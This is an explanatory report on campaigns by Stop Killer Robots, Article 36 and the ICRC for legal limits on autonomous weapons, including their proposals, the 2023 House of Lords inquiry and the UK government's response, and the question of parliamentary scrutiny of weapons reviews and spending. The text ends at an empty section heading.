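# Civil society campaigns for democratic and legal control of autonomous weapons

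## Who is asking for new rules on autonomous weapons, and what rules do they want?

Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon system, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces already own some, mostly for shooting down incoming missiles, and developers are working on machines that would search for targets over wider areas and for longer. Three organisations want binding international rules on such weapons. They are Stop Killer Robots, a worldwide coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs); Article 36, a small British NGO; and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict. Talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing on such rules, with two more years of discussion planned and no firm commitment (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks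 on AI killer robots*, 2026).

Despite the coalition's name, all three want to ban only some of the weapons that fit the definition and put limits on the rest, depending on how the weapons work. "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons", the ICRC (2026) wrote in a paper for governments.

### From activation to strike

A person switches on or launches the weapon. Its sensors then measure heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals in the surroundings. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, a stored pattern representing a type of target, such as the radar signature of a missile. If something matches, the weapon strikes.

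Elizabeth Minor, in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, for Article 36 in April 2023, described a target profile as an encoded approximation of a human concept and warned that it will take in other objects besides the intended ones. A weapon meant to attack enemy tanks, for example, looks for a range of shapes and infrared readings that tanks tend to produce. How much this matters depends on the target. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a profile built from the sonar signature, shape and course of a military submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, but a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over will easily match similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

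So the user chooses a target profile, an area and a period, but not the specific object that will trigger the weapon or the exact time and place of the strike. The ICRC (2021) proposed distinguishing autonomous weapons from others by asking whether a person chose the specific target. By this test, a remotely piloted drone is not autonomous, however much software helps to fly it, and neither is a missile that steers itself to a target someone picked. Software that only recommends targets to an officer doesn't count either. A landmine does, because the definition doesn't require artificial intelligence or any computing at all. States provisionally agreed on much the same wording in 2024, and Article 36's *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed it.

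According to the ICRC, armies want these weapons, among other reasons, to react faster, control ground without putting soldiers on it, continue attacks after the enemy has jammed the radio link, and use more machines per operator.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan and launch attacks. They must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones. They may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because of surrender, wounds or sickness.

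States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether each new weapon would be illegal. They often keep the results of these weapons reviews secret. The NGO Article 36 is named after the article of the protocol that requires the reviews.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, including mines and blinding lasers. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, for most of that time in a Group of Governmental Experts. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

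All three organisations accept that existing law covers autonomous weapons. They complain that states disagree about what the law requires of them, and that it does not address some of the ethical objections.

### A coalition, a specialist and a humanitarian body

Stop Killer Robots lobbies governments and the public for a treaty. Human Rights Watch used to coordinate the campaign, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*. Article 36 is a much smaller, more technical group that works on weapons policy and law. In 2023 it sat on the steering committees of both the global campaign and its British branch.

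Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots also share people. Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing director and a former landmine-clearance worker, was coordinating Stop Killer Robots in 2023 while serving on the UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics advisory panel. Minor, who wrote Article 36's evidence that year, appears as head of policy in Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Their agreement should therefore not count as two independent opinions.

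The ICRC is neutral and does not belong to the campaign, and its work includes preparing and developing the law of war with states. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds told a House of Lords inquiry on 23 March 2023 that the organisation does not often call for new international rules, since doing so can suggest that the existing ones have a gap (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). That caution gives its support more weight than another NGO's would have. Its 2021 background paper cites Article 36 and Human Rights Watch among those who had raised the ethical concerns, so it did not work in isolation.

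### What the ICRC proposed in 2021

From 2015, the ICRC urged states to limit autonomous weapons but left open whether the limits should be law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021, it called for legal rules, recommending two bans and four kinds of limit.

The first ban covers unpredictable weapons, whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The legal reason is that existing law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit. A user who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike can do neither. The user also cannot explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. The ICRC had machine learning especially in mind, because even the designers of such a system may not be able to follow how it reaches a result.

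The ICRC concedes that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, so the difficulty with this ban is deciding how much unpredictability "sufficiently" allows. Its later position paper clarifies this a little but sets no numerical threshold. Under that paper, users must understand the sensors and the profile, know how darkness, weather or enemy deception would affect them, and take account of possible malfunctions.

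The second ban covers weapons that target people. The ICRC gives a legal reason and an ethical one. The legal reason is that whether a person may be attacked depends on their conduct and intention, and can change in seconds. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if the aim is to sell them. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations, but it does not go as far as saying that existing law forbids all of them.

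The ICRC's ethical objection would still apply if engineers built weapons that could recognize surrender. The ICRC argues that a decision to kill needs a human being who deliberates, takes moral responsibility and can hold back even where the law would permit killing. A weapon that kills anyone who fits a profile takes that decision away from a human being and reduces the victim to sensor data. Without this ethical argument, only the legal case remains, and it could weaken as the technology improves.

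All other autonomous weapons would face limits:

- **Type of target.** The ICRC suggested allowing only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. A hotel is a military objective only while troops make use of it, and a bus only while it carries soldiers, so a judgement made at launch can be wrong by the time of the strike.
- **Duration, area and scale.** The longer a weapon stays active, the wider it ranges and the more often it can fire, the likelier it is that the facts have changed since someone assessed them.
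- **Situation of use.** The weapon should operate where there are no civilians or civilian objects, for instance at sea far from shipping lanes. Otherwise a profile meant for military jeeps may match a family car, and bystanders may die beside a genuine target.
- **Human supervision.** Attackers must cancel an attack if they learn that it would be unlawful. Somebody therefore has to be watching, with the time and the means to step in and switch the weapon off.

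The ICRC based these limits on what armed forces were already doing, which makes it harder for governments to call them unworkable. It defended the ban on targeting people in the same way, saying it knew of no such weapons in use apart from anti-personnel mines. That defence is now weaker. A United Nations panel on Libya had reported in March 2021 that strikes on retreating forces involved drones set to attack without a data link to an operator. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* drew attention to the report within days of the ICRC's announcement. The passage it quoted does not establish that a machine chose a human victim. Hinds said in 2023 that she could not tell whether drones in current wars were attacking people in autonomous mode.

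### What later ICRC papers added

In its position paper of October 2025, updated in March 2026, the ICRC keeps the two bans and the four kinds of limit and mainly explains them in more legal detail. Its most consequential addition is the view that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, the last point at which a human being must make a decision. At that point the commander must judge whether every strike that could follow would be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever and whenever it occurs within the weapon's area and period of operation. Nobody can do that for a weapon that roams a city for a day. On this reading, the limits on area, time and target make the legal judgement possible. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an "attack" starts, and a government that rejects its answer need not accept everything that follows from it.

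The paper adds an argument about "no quarter", the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm that cannot recognise surrender or unconsciousness could break this rule by firing repeatedly at people already out of the fight. The paper also has a new provision requiring weapons that nobody can supervise to destroy or neutralise themselves, with a backup that deactivates them. This looks like a loosening, because Hinds had told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that self-deactivation was not enough and that a person must be able to intervene.

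The ICRC has become stricter about targets. In 2021 it gave a restriction to "military objectives by nature" as an example of a possible limit. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, proposed that restriction as a treaty clause. The states' own draft at that point banned weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, but it did not ban targeting people, and it no longer included the restriction to military objectives by nature that had appeared in earlier versions. The ICRC supplied wording for both. It also warned that, outside the battlefield, police forces might adopt weapons that target people, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups or criminals might acquire them. It still called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, preferring to start without the two clauses rather than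 wait for them.

### What the campaigners want

Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots build their proposals around "meaningful human control". According to Minor, this requires users to understand what effects the weapon will have where they use it, including which unintended objects match its target profile. They must also be able to limit how long and over what area it operates, so that they can apply the law to what it does.

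Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* proposes a treaty that would ban weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, for example because nobody can confine them to an area or because the type of target could change mid-mission without human approval. It would also ban all autonomous weapons that target people, "even when used with human control". Other autonomous weapons would be subject to positive obligations, or duties to act. Designers and users would have to make sure that the person in charge understands both the weapon and its surroundings.

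The campaign has worked from this plan since 2019. The original version also included a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Propose Elements of a New Treaty*. Human Rights Watch explained that the ban on targeting people would cover weapons that select people using data as simple as weight, heat or sound.

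These demands overlap heavily with the ICRC's, even in their wording. In 2023 Minor asked for a ban on systems triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The clause the ICRC drafted in 2026 uses the same three nouns, which both took from the ban on anti-personnel mines.

However, the ICRC wants the treaty to specify which objects a weapon may attack and to keep the weapon away from civilians altogether, while the campaigners rely more on what the user must know and be able to do. Moyes, in the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 8 June, argued that rules about users will outlast rules about particular technologies. He is probably right, but "sufficient understanding" is much harder for an outsider to check than a list of permitted targets. Article 36 has tried to reduce this difficulty by asking the British government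 specific questions, such as whether users should set the number of strikes in advance, and whether a weapon that will hit certain civilian objects as well as certain military ones should be kept out of places where the two mix.

The reasons also differ in emphasis. The campaigners object to targeting people mainly because it dehumanises them, and Minor added that biased systems could select victims by race or gender. Moyes thought the duties to understand and limit a weapon could be seen as an interpretation of existing law, whereas the ban on targeting people would be a precaution that society chose to take.

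Some governments resist even reading a new legal standard into the existing wording. In a United Nations transcript of the expert group's 2026 discussions, Turkey said that the words "control" and "human judgment" create no such standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. The first point conflicts with the campaigners' central demand, but they accept the second, since their own definition assumes that a permitted weapon will run for a time without further approval.

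### Five weapons under these rules

Moyes and Hinds told the Lords inquiry, on different days, where particular weapons would fall. They did not discuss exactly the same weapons.

**Ship-based missile defence** would stay legal. Hinds said that air defence systems on warships meet the ICRC's definition, and that militaries, as far as public information shows, mostly use such systems within the law. Moyes said that missile defence systems in general monitor a patch of sky and respond to radar signatures that match their profile, and he regarded that as effectively controlled. The targets are military by nature and the area is narrow.

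The HAROP is harder to classify. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area looking for something that fits its target profile and then dives into it. Moyes put it "on the boundaries" of what Article 36 would accept, because the user becomes less able to predict the result as the flight gets longer, the area larger and the profile more complicated. Hinds did not classify the HAROP by name, but she said that loitering munitions would come under the ICRC's ban if they attacked people autonomously. If the weapon targets only military radars, the ICRC's rules would seem to permit it within tight limits of time and place.

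Moyes said categorically that a border sentry gun set to fire on people by itself should be prohibited. He said guns on the Korean border were capable of this, but nobody was using them that way. Asked whether he would hold to this position if North Korea deployed an identical system, he said he thought so. Hinds did not discuss the gun, but the ban she described on weapons that apply force against people clearly covers it. Human control would not make the gun permissible under either proposal, although a gun that needs an operator to approve each shot is no longer an autonomous weapon.

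Both witnesses would ban **a system that keeps learning its targets after launch**. Moyes called such a system straightforwardly incompatible with operator control, but was not sure that any existed yet. Hinds classed systems whose functioning changes after activation as unpredictable, and said the ICRC had designed its ban on unpredictable systems mainly with future technology in mind.

The **landmine** is the oldest and simplest of the five. Hinds called it a very rudimentary autonomous weapon. Moyes said that the mine ban treaty already prohibits anti-personnel mines, and that its negotiators rejected the argument that added technology could make them acceptable. Neither witness classified anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover. Under the ICRC's proposals, they would be among the weapons that states restrict. A mine that cannot distinguish an army lorry from a bus would be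 hard to reconcile with the proposed limit on targets unless its users kept civilian traffic off the road.

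## What did the campaigners tell the House of Lords, and how was it answered?

In 2023 the ICRC and the campaigners put these proposals to the British Parliament. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, sets up four special committees on particular subjects each parliamentary year. That year it chose artificial intelligence in weapon systems from a list of twenty suggestions, according to UNA-UK, an organisation on the steering committee of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The committee started on 31 January, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords Committee to investigate use of AI-powered weapons systems*. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had suggested it. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution*. It published its report, also called *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December.

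### Witnesses and questioners

The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee published the transcripts of its hearings under the title *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). Georgia Hinds of the ICRC spoke at the first hearing, on 23 March, alongside Noam Lubell of the University of Essex and Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London, two academic lawyers who disagreed with her about a good deal. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, a member of Stop Killer Robots, appeared on 27 April, and Richard Moyes on 8 June. Laura Nolan and Taniel Yusef, also campaigners, appeared on 29 June. Nolan is a software engineer who left Google over Project Maven, a military AI contract. Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge, coordinated technology developers for the British campaign.

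Elizabeth Minor submitted evidence for Article 36, and Peter Burt's *Written Evidence (AIW0008)* came from Drone Wars UK, a founding member of both the global and the British campaigns. A submission from the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, quoted in Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, asked the government to take part in "any and all international processes and fora" on regulating the weapons. The government preferred to keep the subject in the CCW, where Russia was using the consensus rule to block progress.

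Some of the committee's members were sceptical. Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, advised several companies that use AI in defence products. Lord Hamilton, a Conservative once responsible for some of the Ministry of Defence's equipment buying, asked many of the hardest questions.

### Is new law needed?

Hinds argued for a treaty because nearly ten years of CCW talks had not ended the disagreement among states about existing law. She told the Lords committee that she did not want states to settle it by restating the old rules, because they might agree only on the least protective version. Minor pointed out that the law of war gives no guidance on how long a single attack may last or how large an area it may cover, and that autonomous weapons can extend both. She added that European legislators had already written rules on automated decisions in civilian life, where the consequences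 are less severe.

Lubell replied that as soon as a government calls the existing rules insufficient, it admits a gap that others can exploit during the years it takes to write new ones. He also doubted that a treaty would help much, because negotiators would settle on general phrases about human involvement. He could think of twenty situations in which "appropriate" involvement might mean twenty different things. He argued that armed forces need detailed guidance on those situations whether or not there is a treaty.

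Lubell also questioned both of the ICRC's proposed bans. A weapon might circle over an area, attack enemy radars and destroy itself if it finds none. Its user cannot predict where or when it will strike, but Lubell would call it reliable if everything it can do is lawful. On weapons that target people, he said that present systems cannot tell a short soldier with a real gun from a child with a toy one, so using them would already be illegal. He thought states could still validly choose to ban them on ethical grounds.

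The warning about admitting a gap is the weaker part of Lubell's case. A government can maintain that the law already forbids something and still want the rule in writing. Besides, as Lord Browne told him, the people who might exploit the gaps already know where they are. The radar example also assumes that somebody has checked the surroundings, because the weapon isn't reliably lawful otherwise. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist whose group helped to found Stop Killer Robots, pointed out to the Lords committee in June that the radar could be on a hospital roof.

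Lubell's doubts about general wording are harder to answer. They weaken the case for a duty to have "sufficient understanding" of a weapon more than the case for a flat ban. The case for new law is therefore strongest for the ban on targeting people. If engineers solved the problem of the child with the toy gun, the present legal objection would no longer apply, and only a new rule could keep such weapons out of use.

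### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Lord Fairfax compared the weapons with self-driving cars, which people might reject for rare errors even if the cars crashed less often than human drivers. Murray agreed that AI could do better than people at some tasks, such as identifying a tank or responding to an incoming rocket. He told the Lords committee that AI can take in more information and "does not suffer from fatigue, adrenaline or revenge".

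Hinds answered that this argument lacks evidence, because it compares a bad decision by a person with an imagined good one by a machine. When Lord Grocott asked for a specific example of an autonomous weapon that would improve compliance with the law, she could not give one. Murray suggested software that predicts the effects of an attack, but such software would only advise a commander.

She also rejected the claim that autonomous weapons are more precise. Precision can mean hitting the chosen target, which depends on guidance such as GPS or lasers, and a remotely piloted weapon can have the same guidance. But the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target, so in that sense the weapon is less precise. Lubell added that even real precision can lead to civilian deaths. Commanders have used precise weapons for strikes that would once have been unlawful because they would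 have killed too many civilians. These strikes kill fewer civilians than they once would have, but those civilians would not have been killed if the strikes had remained unlawful.

Hinds was right about the evidence, since nobody at the hearing produced any, but that leaves open whether soldiers do better. Her point about precision is sound when a remotely piloted weapon is available. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, the alternative to an autonomous drone may be an artillery barrage, and a drone searching an empty plain for tanks might well kill fewer bystanders than the barrage would. None of the three witnesses made that comparison.

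Even tanks can be difficult to judge as targets. Earl Attlee, who largely supported the government, gave an example in the Lords debate of 19 April 2024 (Hansard, 2024). A drone finds enemy armoured vehicles parked close together in the open, without camouflage, while their crews sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who has read the intelligence reports would see that the unit has given up, but the drone might not recognise this.

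Yusef told the Lords committee that human error remains when soldiers hand over to software, because people choose and label the data and set the thresholds for what counts as a target. She described an image classifier that mistook a cat for a dog because it assigned the picture to whichever category scored highest. She feared that after a strike the army would believe the calculation over the people reporting dead civilians. Lord Sarfraz said he had recently mistaken a dog for a cat himself, and Yusef replied that she assumed he had not shot it.

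Nolan said that people supervise machines very badly, especially machines that are usually right, because the work is so boring. This is awkward for her own side because, if she is right, the ICRC's demand for a human supervisor may protect civilians less than it seems to. She preferred to keep people actively involved in the work.

She also said that a weapon in the field cannot assess whether civilian harm would be excessive, because it cannot determine an attack's value to the wider military campaign. Lubell had agreed in March that no present system could make this assessment, but he predicted only that this would remain true for the time being.

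The lawyers also disagreed about who would be to blame for an unlawful strike. Lubell proposed investigating it as with any other weapon, and withdrawing the system if nobody could explain the fault. A commander who kept using it would then be accountable. Hinds replied that criminal responsibility usually requires intent, and a system that keeps learning may do something nobody intended. Lubell's procedure would hold a commander accountable for a second accident, but it may leave only the state responsible for the first.

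### Giving up a weapon the enemy may keep

Lord Hamilton raised the simplest case of this problem when he asked about the Korean border. Moyes admitted to the Lords committee that the sentry gun would be militarily useful, as the anti-personnel landmine had been, but he would ban it even if North Korea had one. He repeated the campaign's objection that such weapons dehumanise people, and warned that the burden of keeping out of the gun's way would fall on civilians. Armies had long been able to build such weapons but had mostly chosen not to use them, so he wanted to set the limit before that changed.

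Hamilton asked Coyle about Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects Royal Navy ships from missiles and aircraft. She told the Lords committee that missile defence already operated within the law. He pointed out that an attacking aircraft would have a person in it. When the chair concluded that she would ban Phalanx, she said: "If it is targeting humans, yes." Later in the hearing she corrected herself, saying that Phalanx would be regulated rather than banned because it works within tight limits of time and place and does not learn. That answer matches the campaign's proposals but does not deal with the pilot. The ICRC's rules would allow attacks on tanks and warships, which implies that a military vehicle can be targeted even with people inside, but a treaty would need to make that clear.

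The most common version of Hamilton's objection was that Russia might ignore a treaty that Britain obeyed. Hinds replied that countries like Britain follow the law of war whatever the enemy does, and that treaty rules can become customary law binding on states that never signed. (International lawyers generally exempt a state that objected persistently while the custom was forming, so such a rule may not bind Russia.) Coyle said that although no international rule is universally obeyed, the bans on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions had stigmatised those weapons. Yusef added that nobody can accuse a state of breaking a law that does not exist.

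These replies show that a treaty can be worthwhile without Russia, but they leave open whether it would put Britain at a disadvantage. Lubell had warned that armies resist total bans on weapons they find especially useful. On the Korean border the disadvantage looks small, because a gun that needs a soldier's approval to fire can still guard the line in most circumstances. It would be larger in a war like Ukraine's. Attlee argued that a country fighting for survival, with its drones jammed, would have to let them find their own targets unless a treaty prevented it. The campaigners' rules would allow this against tanks, within limits, but not against infantry. A government that accepted the ban could lose a real advantage in such a war, and Moyes's case depends on the moral argument being strong enough to justify that loss.

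### Twelve questions about one phrase

British policy since 2022 has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Minor welcomed this but thought it lacked detail. Yusef asked which contexts the government meant, who would decide what was appropriate, and how anyone could verify it. Coyle objected to the word "involvement" and preferred "control".

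Article 36 had written its questions for the government in 2019, and Minor gave the committee the full list. Five are about whether the government would accept a particular kind of weapon or use, and seven are about whether a particular rule is reasonable.

One question is whether it is acceptable for a user to launch a weapon without knowing which sensor readings it will treat as a target. For example, engineers might train a neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, on pictures of tanks. The officer who launches the weapon would know that it attacks tanks, but not which features of a picture will trigger a strike. If the government finds this unacceptable, it rules out many weapons based on machine learning, but accepting it means that "human involvement" does not require the user to know what triggers a strike.

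Another question concerns weapons whose target profiles can change after activation without a person certifying the change. A third is whether a strike should follow the user's legal judgement soon enough that the judgement still fits the circumstances. A government that answered yes to the third would have trouble approving a weapon that waits beside a road for a month.

These are good questions because any clear answer would commit the government to something. Lubell had wanted much the same thing, for officials to spell out the phrase situation by situation. The government came closest in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), published in February. It said that a battle at sea or a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment. That is a sensible start, but it answers none of the twelve questions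 directly. On weapons that keep learning, the ministry said only that its legal reviews would have to adapt, so it had apparently not ruled them out.

### What the committee recommended, and what the government accepted

| | ICRC and campaign witnesses | Lords committee, December 2023 | Government, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | A broad one, covering any weapon that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention | Separate definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | No official definition |
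| **Human control** | Users who understand the weapon and can limit its area and duration | Meaningful human control in all AI-enabled autonomous weapons, from design to deployment | Agreed, with controls that vary by weapon and setting |
| **International rules** | A binding treaty, with a ban on targeting people | Swift agreement on an "effective international instrument" | Existing law is enough, and talks belong in the CCW |

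The committee adopted less of what the campaigners wanted than its language suggests. It left open whether the instrument should be a treaty or non-binding, and none of its recommendations on law and ethics proposed a ban on targeting people. It listed the time, place and length of a weapon's use among the factors that affect human control, but did not ask for fixed limits on them.

Burt welcomed the call for an instrument. He told Computer Weekly that much of what the government had said about autonomous weapons was "little more than window-dressing", and urged the government to back a ban on "fully autonomous weapon systems". Under the committee's definition, such a ban could cover Phalanx, which Coyle had deliberately exempted. This loose wording and the name Stop Killer Robots help to explain why Hamilton kept asking whether the campaign wanted to ban everything.

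The Ministry of Defence changed its argument against adopting an official definition. It had first told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks. The committee replied in *Aspiration vs reality* that a future-proof definition was possible. In February the ministry gave a more political reason, that others would use an official definition as the starting point for a ban, which would be "a threat to UK Defence interests". Yet the committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, which the government would not adopt, matched almost word for word a description in a paper that Britain had sponsored at the CCW in Geneva in March 2023. Minor had quoted it in her evidence.

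The campaigners and the ministry agree on human control but define it differently. Campaigners want the person using the weapon to understand and limit it. The ministry's definition includes decisions by many people at many stages, including design, testing and setting the rules for an operation. Those decisions matter, but they cannot replace the user's knowledge of what is in the target area that day.

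The government cited the same March 2023 paper, which contained draft articles on autonomous weapons, as evidence of its work on international rules. Yusef had already told the Lords committee that the first article amounted to saying that illegal weapons are illegal.

### The debate of April 2024

Lord Lisvane, the committee's chair, gave the government's response "two cheers". Lord Mitchell, another member, called it tepid and sometimes wrong. Hamilton, who had signed the report, told the House he was certain nothing would come of the call to tighten international law.

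According to Hansard, Houghton called some of the expert witnesses "technical doom-mongers" and said that others seemed to earn their living by turning a practical problem of managing a battlefield into "an ethical challenge of Gordian complexity". His criticism was fair for some of the hearings. In June even Lord Browne, who was more sympathetic to regulation, had to plead for a technical answer on whether algorithms could judge civilian harm, though Nolan then gave him one in a few sentences. Houghton's complaint about how others earned their living is weakened by his own declared advisory roles with three companies interested in military AI.

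His position was also closer to the campaigners' than it sounded. In June he had proposed to "proceed with caution" on two conditions: no weapon should enter service if people could not understand or predict its autonomous behaviour, and all other weapons should remain under meaningful human control. The first condition resembles the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, and the second uses the campaign's phrase. By April he was urging the minister not to let "undue caution" hold back progress.

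The Earl of Minto, replying as defence minister, said that a definition would not make the weapons' use more lawful, and that states that ignore the law could use a definition to constrain states that obey it. He said a swift international agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries". He also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. If that is true in the ordinary sense of "fully autonomous", Britain would lose little from a ban. If it is true only in a narrower sense that excludes Phalanx in automatic mode, Parliament needs the definition to know what the minister has promised. Clement-Jones had asked him to explain how new law would threaten Britain's defence interests. Minto said there was no time to answer his many questions and promised to write.

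## Should parliaments scrutinise the buying of autonomous weapons?

When Minto told the Lords that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons, they had no way to check. The Ministry of Defence buys the weapons, employs the lawyers who review them and decides how much to publish about the weapons and the reviews. Parliament could learn more from published spending figures, disclosure of weapons reviews, access to classified material for its select committees, votes before a purchase or deployment, or reports after use. Some of these measures would reveal far more than others, and most need not delay a purchase.

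### Who has asked for this?

In their evidence to the Lords inquiry, the campaigners asked for very little on Parliament's behalf, and neither Minor nor Burt asked for it to examine purchases. Minor recommended that the government consult civil society, academics and the technology sector, and otherwise concentrated on international law. Burt wanted an Artificial Intelligence Act with no military exemption, and a regulator independent of government whose powers would cover the armed forces. He thought the ministry's internal regulators were less open than civilian ones and had lower standards.

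The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had come closer to calling for such scrutiny in 2022. In UNA-UK's *UK Stop Killer Robots*, an analysis of ministers' answers to Parliament, the campaign asked how the government would ensure "independent scrutiny, including from parliament" of the lines it drew between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. This request concerned policy rather than contracts. It should not be attributed to individual members such as Article 36 and Amnesty International UK, because the campaign is a network and had explained in its *Submission to the 2020 Integrated Review* (2020) that members did not necessarily endorse every point.

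The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee wanted "democratic endorsement" of autonomous weapons, which it thought required giving Parliament a larger role in decisions about them. According to Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons*, the committee said that oversight depends on having information, anticipating problems instead of reacting to them, and being able to hold ministers to account. The committee, whose members included a former defence secretary and a former head of the armed forces, did not oppose buying such weapons, so the case for scrutiny is separate from the case for a ban. Someone who wants Britain to buy autonomous weapons quickly may still want to know whether they work and are legal.

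### Asking ministers

Campaigners had been using ordinary parliamentary procedures for some time before the inquiry. UNA-UK counted more than 20 parliamentary questions and 10 spoken interventions in about two years, mostly by an informal cross-party group. In November 2021 Lord Browne proposed an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill that would have required the government to review what AI in weapons meant for British forces. The amendment did not pass, but the minister promised to engage with parliamentarians and civil society.

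In August and September 2022, peers submitted nine written questions about the ministry's new AI strategy. In the most informative answer, the government said that people could exercise control by setting a system's operating parameters, not only by supervising it in real time. This means that a weapon could be under "human control" with nobody watching it. When the Bishop of Oxford asked what assessment the government had made of the ethical problems of weapons that target people, the government replied that it was aware of ethical concerns in general, but mentioned no assessment.

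The campaign concluded from these replies that parliamentarians should ask about specific policies instead of inviting the government to give more detail. That is sound advice. A written answer puts a policy on the record, but a minister can still choose to be vague, and written questions are a poor way to find out about a weapon the ministry has not disclosed.

### Publishing what the ministry spends

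The committee recommended that the Ministry of Defence publish its annual spending on AI in its regular statistics. It said that without these figures nobody could judge whether Britain was spending a sensible amount or compare its spending with that of other countries. The ministry replied that AI is usually one component of a larger system, and that separating out its cost would be like pricing the AI in a smartphone. Lord Stevens of Birmingham, an independent peer, agreed with the ministry in the April 2024 debate, calling the cost "financially impossible to demarcate".

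According to Hansard, Minto then told the same debate that the ministry had spent more than £54 million on AI research in the previous financial year and £115 million over three years. He said spending on AI outside pure research was "probably" nearer £400 million. The ministry can therefore produce an estimate, though the largest figure is rough. Without a published method, however, nobody can compare one minister's estimate with the next. The ministry said it was looking for a better way to measure the total and planned to make AI a separate category in its purchasing records.

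Even an accurate figure for military AI would be a poor measure of autonomous weapons, because it would include software for logistics and back offices and leave out any weapon that picks its targets with a simple sensor and no AI. A list of programmes, with a line on what each system does, would be more useful. Drone Wars UK compiled a list of military AI programmes from outside government in *Killing By Code*, but the Ministry of Defence refused to give the group or the national media any details of three Royal Air Force programmes, called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. Parliament would have a stronger claim to that information than a campaign group does.

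### Weapons reviews that nobody outside can read

Officials had told the Lords inquiry that weapons reviews were one of the safeguards that would keep British weapons within the law. In June 2023, Browne asked Moyes to confirm that nobody could independently assess whether Britain was meeting its duty to carry out these reviews, because it published nothing about them. Moyes told the committee that British practice might be good, but "we do not know, because it is not public". Other governments do not know either. When each state reviews its weapons in private, he said, no shared standard develops, and each is asking the others to trust it.

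A review tests a weapon against existing law, which Moyes thinks lacks clear tests of how well users must understand a weapon or how tightly they must limit the area and duration of its use, so publication was not his main concern. A published review might show only that a weapon had met a standard he considers too low. It would still be useful because it would show how a government interprets the law, which states have disagreed about for years in Geneva.

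The witnesses and members were less reliable on how many states carry out reviews. Browne said that 174 countries had signed up to the relevant protocol but only eight appeared to do reviews, and shortly afterwards he referred to six. Sharkey had just said that about 12 were capable of doing them, which may explain part of the difference, but Browne did not explain his own two figures. He also counted the United States, which reviews its weapons but has never ratified the protocol. None of these numbers is firm, and secrecy makes a proper count difficult, but they all suggest that only a small minority of states, including Britain, carry out reviews.

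Serving military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre do Britain's reviews, and their findings go into the instructions for using the weapon, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*. These lawyers presumably know the subject well, but they work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

The committee asked the ministry to show Parliament that its review system was effective, particularly for weapons that keep learning after deployment, and to set thresholds for when a weapon needs a new review. It did not ask the ministry to publish individual reviews. The ministry answered that a second review would be appropriate if an update materially changed a weapon, but it did not say what counts as material. Its answer also did not address weapons that change by learning, without an update, which were the committee's reason for asking. To show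 its openness, the ministry pointed to the evidence and private briefings it had already given.

Some secrecy is justified, because a published review that described a target profile in detail would help an enemy evade the weapon. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who researches autonomous weapons, told the Lords committee that he would defeat a system trained to recognise grey tanks with large turrets by painting his turret pink. But the ministry could publish the questions its lawyers ask, the number of weapons they have rejected or restricted, and the changes that trigger a new review without describing any sensors. Browne said that the United States does publish material about its reviews.

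### Letting select committees see secret material

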